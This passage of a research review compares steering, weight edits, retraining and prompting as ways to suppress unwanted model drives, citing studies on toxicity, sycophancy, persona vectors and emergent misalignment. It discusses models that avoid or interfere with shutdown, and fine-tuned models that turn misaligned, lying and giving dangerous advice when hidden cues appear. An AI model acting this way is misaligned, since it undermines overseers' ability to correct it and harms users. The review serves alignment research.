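The table shows the percentage of toxic output, with MMLU accuracy in brackets. For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3% of its original value.

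| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5 (60.8) | 18.5 (53.1) | 29.4 (74.2) |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 (60.0) | 4.5 (51.8) | 14.2 (73.1) |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.6 (59.8) | 3.5 (51.8) | 9.8 (73.0) |
| CAST | 11.5 (59.1) | 14.1 (53.1) | 11.1 (74.3) |
| MERA | 13.2 (59.3) | 4.6 (52.2) | 15.3 (72.1) |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 (60.0) | 6.9 (52.9) | 16.3 (72.7) |

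The last three methods are also conditional. CAST switches steering on or off depending on the input, MERA scales the steering strength by the distance from a boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation designed to affect only the inputs that need steering.

This comparison is like-for-like within each model. On all three models, DSAS removed more toxicity than the fixed vector alone, while MMLU accuracy fell by nearly the same amount. But when the researchers combined DSAS with ITI, another way of adding a vector, it removed slightly less toxicity than CAST on both Qwen models, and CAST lost no MMLU accuracy on Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same scores they report. The same practice made Raj's 1-point settings look safer than they were.

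In an informal test, the researchers built a vector to steer a model away from bananas and asked it to continue a story about an old man who lived in a forest. The model started writing about computer code with the fixed vector alone, but kept writing about the old man with the gate, even at twice the strength.

A gate doesn't limit what the edit does on the tokens it flags, so its safety depends on how well the classifier picks those tokens. Toxicity is fairly easy to recognise because it shows in the words. A drive to avoid shutdown may be harder. If the classifier was trained on conversations about being unplugged, the gate might stay closed when an agent reads a configuration file that schedules its own shutdown. It might also open whenever a user asks how to turn off a computer. Siu and colleagues ran into this second problem with their conditional edit for bias, which often acted on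 ordinary instructions. A classifier that has learned nothing useful will give scores near 0.5, so the edit will steer every token at about half strength.

### Capping activations

Activation capping needs no separate classifier. *The Assistant Axis* uses it to stop a model from drifting out of its usual assistant character. With $v$ as the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as the minimum allowed value, the edit is

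$$h' = h - \min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)\,v$$

If $\tau$ is 3, the edit leaves an activation that extends 5 units along $v$ unchanged and raises one that extends 1 unit to 3. Adding a vector of length 2 along $v$ would also raise the second activation to 3, but it would push the first from 5 to 7.

The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the values along $v$ for 912,000 answers from each model, some in its normal character and some playing other roles. They had to apply the cap to several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no reported loss of ability on four tests totalling 3,112 questions.

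The edit acts on ordinary text more often than the formula might suggest. The chosen minimum is close to the model's average value when it answers as the assistant, so some normal answers presumably fall below it and the edit changes them slightly. One of the four tests measured emotional intelligence, because the researchers suspected that capping might weaken it.

What counts as normal also depends on the text used to set the minimum. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the assistant direction separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B and compared the model's average activation without role-playing in each language to a minimum set on English. Only the English average was above that minimum. A cap that doesn't move the average English answer would therefore move the average answer in all 30 other languages, and would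 move answers furthest in languages with little text on the web.

The direction also varied by language. Its cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the Swahili result, since two separate estimates of the Swahili direction had a cosine of 0.89 with each other. But when Yoo and colleagues steered models away from the assistant character in nine languages, using each language's own direction raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English one.

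These measurements predict that an English cap will interfere more in other languages, but they don't show how much harm it will do there. Any edit meant to act only on abnormal activations has the same weakness, so a developer should repeat the ability tests in every language the model is used in.

### Protecting particular behaviours

Another approach is to list the behaviours that must not change and design the edit around them. The simplest version, *orthogonalisation*, removes from the steering vector $v$ whatever lies along a protected direction $w$ of length 1:

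$$v' = v - (v\cdot w)\,w$$

The new vector $v'$ adds nothing along $w$ at the edited layer. If the original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3, $v'$ keeps 95% of its length, so the edit loses little of its strength. If the cosine similarity is 0.8, it keeps only 60%.

Making an edit vector orthogonal to $w$ doesn't reliably protect the behaviour associated with $w$. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) did this at every layer and found that the new vector still produced the target behaviour, but could also produce the behaviour it was supposed to leave alone. Overlap between the two directions therefore can't fully explain the side effect.

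The earlier toy example of side effects with opposite signs shows how this can happen. The vectors added for behaviours A and B were already at right angles, so orthogonalising them would change nothing, yet steering towards A raised B by 0.4. Removing the part of A's vector, (1, 0), that lies along B's weights, (0.4, 1), instead gives about (0.86, −0.34). Adding this new vector leaves B unchanged and still raises A by 1.03.

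The direction to protect is therefore the one that later layers use to produce the behaviour. In a real model, the experimenter has to estimate that direction, and later layers are not linear.

Directions learned for the purpose have worked better. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* presents a way to learn which part of a steering vector makes the model less safe. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, a sycophancy vector raised the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards by 10.6 percentage points. Removing the average of the harmful parts learned from three other vectors cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the effect on sycophancy. Removing the harmful part learned separately for each vector brought the success rate below that of the unsteered model. This comparison is also like for like, because the model and the original vector stayed the same.

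Choosing what to protect from an edit requires considering what the targeted drive could be confused with. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in to a user who has no evidence from changing one's mind in response to good evidence. An edit that suppresses the first behaviour could easily harm the second. The paper tries orthogonalising the directions for the two behaviours, but only on multiple-choice questions, and presents this as a preliminary exploration, not a full solution.

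An edit can also protect a mechanism, such as attention, the process that selects which earlier tokens a model draws on. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the parts of a steering vector that would shift attention away from the tokens the model was focusing on. Those parts were a small fraction of the vector's length, and the edit kept over 95% of its effect without them.

### Protecting everything at once

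A list of protected behaviours will always leave something out. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect all directions without naming them. Their method, COAST, holds fixed the activation's length and requires a chosen cosine with the target direction. Among the activations $x$ that meet both conditions, it picks the one that minimises

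$$(x-h)^{\top} S\,(x-h)$$

where $S$ is a matrix computed from the model's activations on a sample of text. It assigns a higher cost to directions in which those activations are usually large. If $S$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving by 1 along the first axis costs nine times as much as moving by 1 along the second.

On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure correlated with accuracy on six benchmarks more strongly than −0.9. That is encouraging, but differences in steering strength may explain much of the correlation. Stronger steering moves activations further and lowers accuracy, so if strength was the main thing that varied, almost any measure of distance would correlate strongly with accuracy.

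COAST protects the directions along which activations are largest, while the Fisher information identifies the directions that most affect the next token. A direction can have large activations along it but little influence on the next token. COAST then protects it even though it hardly matters for that prediction, although it might matter for a later one.

A developer can also train the model to tolerate steering. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), an early example, adds a randomly chosen steering vector during training, at a random positive or negative strength, and penalises the KL divergence between the steered model's output and the original model's. The steered model comes first in the formula, so the penalty is heaviest when steering makes a previously unlikely token probable.

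According to the paper, this training could in theory weaken the effect of steering on any behaviour, including the intended one. The developer therefore has to measure efficacy again after training. Training can also harm the model when no steering is applied. To limit this, the researchers left some training batches unsteered.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained an edit to the model's activations and left its weights unchanged. They started from LinEAS, which learns to transform activations on toxic text so that they resemble activations on harmless text. They then trained a gate together with the transformation and penalised any change to activations on neutral sentences. Under the same budget as in the table, toxicity fell from 9.8% to 5.2% on the smaller Qwen model, from 6.5% to 1.6% on Gemma, and from 15.6% to 12.9% on the larger Qwen. MMLU accuracy was slightly higher than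 with LinEAS alone in all three cases, and perplexity was slightly worse.

### Editing the weights

Weight edits and steering can each make some changes that the other can't. A layer takes in the running total $x$ and adds its own contribution $F(x)$, giving $x + F(x)$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains that changing the layer's weights changes $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ as it was. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it can't adjust the two parts separately.

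The effect of a weight edit also depends on the input. Adding a matrix $\Delta$ to a layer's weights changes the output for an input $z$ by $\Delta z$, which can be large for some texts and zero for others. A fixed steering vector adds the same amount every time. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the example of amplification, which multiplies whatever already lies along a direction. Unlike adding a vector, amplification can't create a feature that was absent.

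In *weight arithmetic*, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show more of a behaviour, subtracts the original weights from the new ones, and then subtracts some multiple of that difference from the original weights. The difference includes everything the fine-tuning changed, so if the training examples were also unusually blunt, subtracting it may make the model less blunt as well as weakening the behaviour.

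Weight differences may have the advantage of combining well. According to *First-Order Steering* (2026), earlier work has combined several learned weight changes accurately, while existing steering methods struggle to apply several vectors at once. The paper converts weight changes into steering vectors and reports that these control both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods do. This would help a developer who wanted to weaken two drives at once, but accurate control of the targeted behaviours doesn't show that other behaviours stayed the same.

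### When edits accumulate

Repeated edits can add up to serious damage even when each one looks harmless. Most of the evidence comes from editing facts. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tracked performance on general tasks as edits accumulated in GPT-2 XL and early Llama models. Its remedy, RECT, keeps only the largest changes in each weight update. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that RECT doesn't preserve general abilities over a long series of edits.

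AlphaEdit, published after RECT, seemed to offer a guarantee. Let $K_0$ be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that a layer receives when the model uses facts that should not change. AlphaEdit restricts each edit so that

$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

If this held exactly, the layer's output for those facts would stay the same after any number of edits. For example, if the protected inputs all have the form $(a, 0)$, an edit that responds only to the second number has no effect on them.

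But real inputs use every direction at least slightly. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that AlphaEdit therefore treats directions the protected inputs rarely use as if they were unused. In the example, a protected input might be $(1, 0.01)$, so 1% of each edit would leak into it. One edit would hardly matter, but 2,000 edits in the same direction would change that input's output by 20 times the effect of a full edit. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the protection is approximate in any case, because researchers estimate the unused directions from a limited sample of inputs.

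Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The leakage kept growing under AlphaEdit and was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no such guarantee. Their own method, BetaEdit, brings back a penalty on changes to the protected facts and also protects the results of earlier edits. They prove that taking earlier edits into account makes the total change to the weights smaller, provided the edits don't conflict. They report that BetaEdit still works after 10,000 edits on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, by which point existing methods have usually ruined the model's general abilities and can hardly change a fact.

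*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* also found that AlphaEdit withstands more edits than the other methods tested before general abilities collapse. But its explanation for the collapse is different: AlphaEdit protects stored facts, while repeated edits mainly disturb the directions that support general abilities. Both explanations could be right. The second is more worrying for edits to drives, because it implies that even an exact guarantee would fail if it covered the wrong inputs.

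A developer might edit several drives over the life of a model, though probably not 2,000. If the developer compares each new version only with the one before it, ten edits could each stay within a 1-point limit on capability loss and together lower capability by nearly 10 points. Developers should also compare every version with the original model and repeat the tests for the drives they edited earlier.

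## Is editing less costly than retraining or prompting?

A developer who wants to weaken a drive could edit the model's activations, but further training or an instruction in the prompt might have the same effect. Both alternatives also have side effects, so the damage from an edit is a reason to reject it only if an alternative would achieve the same change in behaviour with less damage.

### The case for each option

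Supporters of editing point out that it needs little data or computation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples per concept, which a language model wrote for less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent. Building a simple steering vector then takes one pass of the model over those examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that steering leaves the weights unchanged and lets the operator set the strength to any value. A prompt has no such strength setting, and fine-tuning takes a new round of training. An operator who finds a problem with a run-time edit can also switch it off at once.

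The other claimed advantage is that researchers can inspect the change. Wu and colleagues got mostly poor results from steering, but they still say some steering methods are interpretable in a way that prompting is not. A steering vector is a single list of numbers, which a researcher can compare with the directions for other behaviours. However, such comparisons predicted side effects poorly in Ong and colleagues' audit. Wentworth's plan to retarget a model's search would give the model a new goal without reducing its abilities, but current edits do far less than that.

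The argument for retraining is that a drive may depend on computations throughout the network. A steering vector changes the activations at one or a few layers, and the later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Training can adjust all the layers together and use examples from many contexts to make the new behaviour consistent. Researchers seldom make this argument explicitly, perhaps because training is already the usual way to change a model. *VSPO* (2026) comes close to making it, describing steering as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning and then building steering into reinforcement learning to get a more persistent change.

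Prompting needs no training and no access to the model's internals, and anyone can read the instruction. Its main weakness is that other text can counteract it. Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks among the limits of both prompting and fine-tuning. An edit can sometimes keep working despite hostile text. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, for example, worked even when the model was prompted to conceal its failures.

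### Two benchmarks that favour prompting

AxBench compares all three options on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model has to bring the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the request ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

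$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so an answer that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the request gets 0. An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5.

Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.89. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, although Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small additions to the weights, scored 0.62. Adding a difference between average activations, the standard way to make a steering vector, scored 0.24, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. Prompting also gained the most from a larger model, rising from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the simple steering vector did no better.

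The comparison between steering and fine-tuning depends partly on how methods are classified. LoReFT, which came second with 0.74, learns a change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues count it as steering, which seems more accurate. If it is steering, a well-trained edit scored higher on AxBench than both kinds of weight training. Sparse autoencoders scored low, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that they came close to LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure chose and labelled the features.

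AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, adds nine more: MMLU, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, the success rate of harmful requests, and the refusal of harmless ones. It tests 23 methods on the same two models. Yang and colleagues divide each loss by its measure's range, then average the eleven results. If relevance fell by 1 point out of 2, MMLU accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, and nothing else changed, the combined side effect would be $(0.5 + 0.05)/11 = 0.05$.

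On both models, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline while keeping the combined side effect as small. For the baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It comes from *Steer Like the LLM* and learns to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations.

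Prompting may not always be the better choice. A-PSR reached higher concept scores than the baseline prompt, so a developer who needs a very strong effect might accept the extra damage. The ranking also depends a little on which side effects matter most. Yang and colleagues recalculated the combined score with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, there were more than 99.8% of cases in which no other method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When a few measures carried most of the weight, that figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

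SteerScope partly supports the claim that editing needs little data. With 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the larger model's overall score by 0.91, compared with 0.32 for full fine-tuning and 0.09 for LoRA. The simple steering vector raised the score by 0.21. But prompting raised it by 1.06 with no examples.

### Other languages, and the limits of the benchmarks

Yang and colleagues also built each edit from English examples and tested it on the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the larger model, relative to the unedited model in the same language. A negative loss is an improvement.

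| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 96% |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 80% |
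| Simple steering vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 88% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 83% |

The intended effect mostly carried over to the other languages, but the damage was often greater there. This was clearer in the smaller model, where the simple steering vector raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency was 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect on that model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more. This fits Yoo and colleagues' prediction that an edit set using English text will interfere more in other languages.

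Retraining was not reliably more consistent. LoRA's loss of relevance on the larger model rose from 0.19 in English to 0.51 in other languages, the largest increase in the table. The two prompts also differed a lot. The fixed prompt is an instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, and it reduced relevance more than twice as much as A-PSR did for about the same concept gain. A developer who compares an edit with a careless prompt could easily conclude that editing is better.

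These benchmarks are weaker evidence about drives than their size suggests. They measure how well a method adds a topic to an answer, which a model can do by following an instruction. Weakening a drive means removing something, and a model that avoids shutdown might not obey an instruction to stop avoiding it. Some of the lost relevance is also unavoidable when the task is to mention a bridge while answering an unrelated question.

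Both models are small and old, and SteerScope again covers only 20 concepts for full fine-tuning (15 of them in the language test on the larger model). It also tests each fine-tuned model at a single setting, but chooses from 14 strengths for most steering methods. Shorter or gentler training might have given a better balance.

### Steering against a trait, or towards it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares editing a model after training with editing it during training. The traits it targets, such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, are closer to drives. An automated procedure takes a trait's name and description and writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the activations that the two sets of prompts produce.

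They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that gave the models bad traits. Training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, for example, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Subtracting the persona vector from the trained model's activations reversed these changes but lowered its MMLU score.

The researchers' other method, *preventative steering*, adds the vector for the bad trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose a model can fit the training data only if its activations extend 3 units along the evil direction, and they start at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activations reach 3. If the experimenter adds 2 units during training, the activations are already at 3, so the weights don't need to change to move them there. Removing the 2 units after training returns the activations to 1. Anthropic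 reports that this limited the traits with "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores.

A follow-up experiment compared preventative steering with steering after training. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 recent facts, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Steering against hallucination after training returned the hallucination score to its original level but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering brought hallucination down to the same level and left accuracy at 79%. It also preserved MMLU scores, which steering after training did not. This is the clearest evidence that steering with the same direction can do less damage during training than after it, though it comes from one small model.

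### Did preventative steering really cost so little?

One reader doubted that preventative steering preserves a model's general ability. The reader noted that for the evil trait, a coefficient of 1 lowered the trait score from about 90% to 50%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%. The figure has separate panels for steering after training and steering during training (preventative steering), and the reader didn't say which panel these numbers came from. According to the caption, steering after training reduces ability. The numbers confirm what the researchers reported if they describe steering after training, but contradict the claim if they describe preventative steering.

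Independent measurements make such a large loss during training look unlikely. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried preventative steering on the same two models and on Qwen 2.5 14B, at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. For each model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths. On Llama it stayed between 58.0% and 62.9%. But Tang and colleagues tested only sycophancy and hallucination, steered one layer at a time, and ran each setting once. So the objection remains unresolved for the evil trait when the training data are harmful.

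The original researchers directly tested the evil vector on harmless data by adding it at a strength of 3 while training a model on correct medical answers. The model scored 72.4% on MMLU before training, 72.3% after training with the vector, and 68.8% after the same training without it. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% in both trained models. The researchers described the experiment as preliminary.

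They later tested harmless data more thoroughly, with correct medical answers and answers the model had generated itself. Preventative steering lowered the sycophancy and hallucination scores from their original levels to about zero and hardly changed MMLU accuracy. The earlier arithmetic explains why the traits fell. If fitting the data takes 1 unit of the trait and the experimenter adds 2, training has to bring the model's own contribution down to −1. Removing the 2 units then leaves the model with less of the trait than it started with.

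This may matter more to a developer than the original result, because the model already had some of each trait before training. Training a model on its own answers while adding a vector changes the weights so that they subtract that vector. This makes the edit permanent, apparently without the loss of ability that often comes with subtracting the vector at run time. It is unclear why training would preserve ability better, although it can spread the adjustment over many layers. The evidence again comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and MMLU was the only ability test.

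Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering has a large side effect on refusal that MMLU does not detect. With the hallucination vector at a strength of 3, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 61% to 22% on Llama, from 72% to 4% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 91% to 6% on Qwen 2.5 14B. Hallucination, which the edit was meant to reduce, fell much less, to between 70% and 95%.

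In this case the side effect looks beneficial, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether the models also refused more harmless requests. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the tests gave conflicting results. On Llama, for example, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often, but in another test the model complied with unsafe requests slightly less often.

### What retraining can damage

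The same study shows that fine-tuning can have larger side effects than the steering added to it. Without steering, HarmBench attacks succeeded against Llama 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data and 61% after training on the hallucination data. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers weakened Llama's tendency to refuse, and that steering mostly counteracted this.

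The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained models such as GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites one possible explanation, that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one narrow area.

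Later work casts doubt on the claim that retraining produces consistent behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do to prevent misalignment. On standard questions, with up to 90% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the models were told to format their answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

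The cue doesn't have to be technical. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles a developer's attempt at repair. They trained models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues about code. A developer who retrained a model to accept shutdown could likewise see perfect results on questions about being unplugged, while the old behaviour persisted in settings that resembled the original training. Dubiński and colleagues note that the repairs still lowered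 the rate of misbehaviour when cues were present.

These experiments are of limited use for comparison with editing because the experimenters deliberately trained on harmful data. A developer trying to weaken a drive would train on good examples, and Kaczér and colleagues note that harmless data cause emergent misalignment much less often. Edited models need the same test with cues before anyone can say they do better.

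### Combining editing with training

Developers who fine-tune can limit the damage in several ways. Kaczér and colleagues judged each defence by whether it prevented emergent misalignment, whether the model still learned its task, and whether its answers stayed coherent. The most direct defence adds the KL divergence from the original model to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

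A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to the original. This prevented misalignment, but the model learned poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required very different behaviour. Because the penalty applies to the training text, it also limits the change that training is meant to produce. Measuring the penalty on neutral text would avoid that conflict, though it could miss damage that appears only near the target.

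Preventative steering with an evil vector worked well when the model learned from example answers, but with reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task. A related defence, inoculation prompting, replaces the vector with a system prompt that tells the model to misbehave. The developer uses this prompt during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that this is simpler than other changes to training because it requires only new prompts. Kaczér and colleagues found it effective on a 32-billion-parameter model but less so on a 7-billion-parameter one. Dubiński and colleagues found that the removed prompt could later trigger misbehaviour, as could prompts of similar form with the opposite meaning.

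The best results came from mixing in well-chosen examples of good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues compared how badly a misaligned model and an aligned one predicted each candidate answer, and chose the answers with the largest relative gap. For example, if the aligned model's loss is 1.0 on two answers and the misaligned model's is 1.5 on the first and 1.1 on the second, the method selects the first. They also left out refusals, which had made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Randomly chosen examples prevented less misalignment and reduced coherence more.

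Casademunt and colleagues took another mixed approach in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning. They find directions for concepts that the model should not rely on and ablate those directions during training. Moving activations along an ablated direction can't lower the training loss, so training doesn't push the model to strengthen that concept. After training, the developer removes the ablation and uses the model normally.

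Ablating an unwanted direction during training makes it useless for the task, whereas preventative steering supplies the direction so that training doesn't need to add it. In both cases the final model runs without the edit, so it avoids the usual side effects of steering at run time. But the later layers have trained on altered activations, and restoring the original ones could cause new problems, so the developer has to audit the model after removing the edit. The model might also learn the unwanted concept through a direction that nobody ablated.

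### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison of side effects requires methods that are equally effective. Suppose the unedited model interferes with a shutdown script in 40% of test runs and the developer wants 10%. The experimenter would adjust the strength of the edit, the amount of training and the wording of the prompt on one set of situations until each method reached 10%, then check whether the three methods still matched on a new set. If one couldn't reach 10%, the experimenter should report that it wasn't effective enough, because a weak intervention will nearly always appear to have few side effects.

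The same held-out audits would then test all three models for ability, coherence, other behaviours, and responses to hostile inputs and other languages. The audits should include cues from the training data, since a retrained model may behave well only when those cues are absent. Each method also needs its own control. For an edit, the control is an unrelated direction at a matched dose. For retraining, it could be an equal amount of training on unrelated data, and for prompting, an unrelated instruction of the same length. Retraining needs several runs, because a single run may be unusually good or bad.

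The last step is to count costs over the period of use. If $S$ is the cost of building and auditing the change, $r$ the extra running cost per request, $d$ the expected cost of collateral damage per request, and $N$ the number of requests, the total is

$$S + N(r + d)$$

A simple edit adds negligible computation when the model runs. Adding a vector to one layer takes about 4,000 additions per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token. A prompt adds more computation because the model has to process it, although providers can store and reuse that work. Side effects can matter far more than the computation either method adds.

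The best choice between editing and retraining depends on how long the change will last. As an invented example, suppose an edit adds 2 wrong answers per 100 requests and retraining adds 0.5, each wrong answer costs $1, and retraining costs $15,000 more to build and audit. The edit's extra errors then cost 1.5 cents per request, so retraining becomes cheaper after a million requests. In an emergency that lasts 50,000 requests, the extra errors cost only $750, so the edit is cheaper.

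For every new version of the model, the developer has to build a new steering vector or repeat the training. The developer can reuse an old prompt as written, but it may affect the new model differently, so all three methods need a new audit.

### Which option suits which purpose

For diagnosis, editing is the best choice. A prompt can't show whether a particular pattern of activity carries a drive, and retraining changes too much at once. Researchers can use a run-time edit to test one direction and then remove it, so its side effects never reach users. Directions are also better at detecting concepts than at changing them. In AxBench, only sparse autoencoders steered worse than the simple steering vector among the methods named above. But the vector was among the best at recognising whether a text contained a concept, ranking a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the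 time.

Diagnosis can also improve training. Anthropic used persona vectors to score a large set of real conversations by how likely each was to teach a bad trait. Training on the highest-scoring examples strengthened the trait, and a language model judge had rated some of them harmless. Requests for romantic roleplay, for example, activated the sycophancy vector. A developer could remove such examples before training instead of editing the model later.

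For a temporary repair, current evidence supports trying a carefully written prompt first. A prompt takes few resources, is reversible, and had the best balance of efficacy and side effects in SteerScope. If the prompt fails, or users can override it, a run-time edit is a reasonable stopgap, provided that it keeps capability loss within a set limit and acts only where needed. The case for prompting is weaker for drives than for topics, because a model may follow an instruction about what to mention more readily than one that conflicts with a drive.

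For a permanent change, retraining is the better starting point, preferably with preventative steering or selected examples to limit unwanted learning. The follow-up on new facts supports this, since the model kept far more of what it had learned under preventative steering. A lasting edit would also keep causing errors while it was active, and the effects of several permanent weight edits could add up. But retraining's advantage is provisional, because no experiment described here compares editing, retraining and prompting as ways to weaken shutdown avoidance at equal efficacy, and emergent misalignment shows that training can do more harm than the behaviour it was meant to fix.
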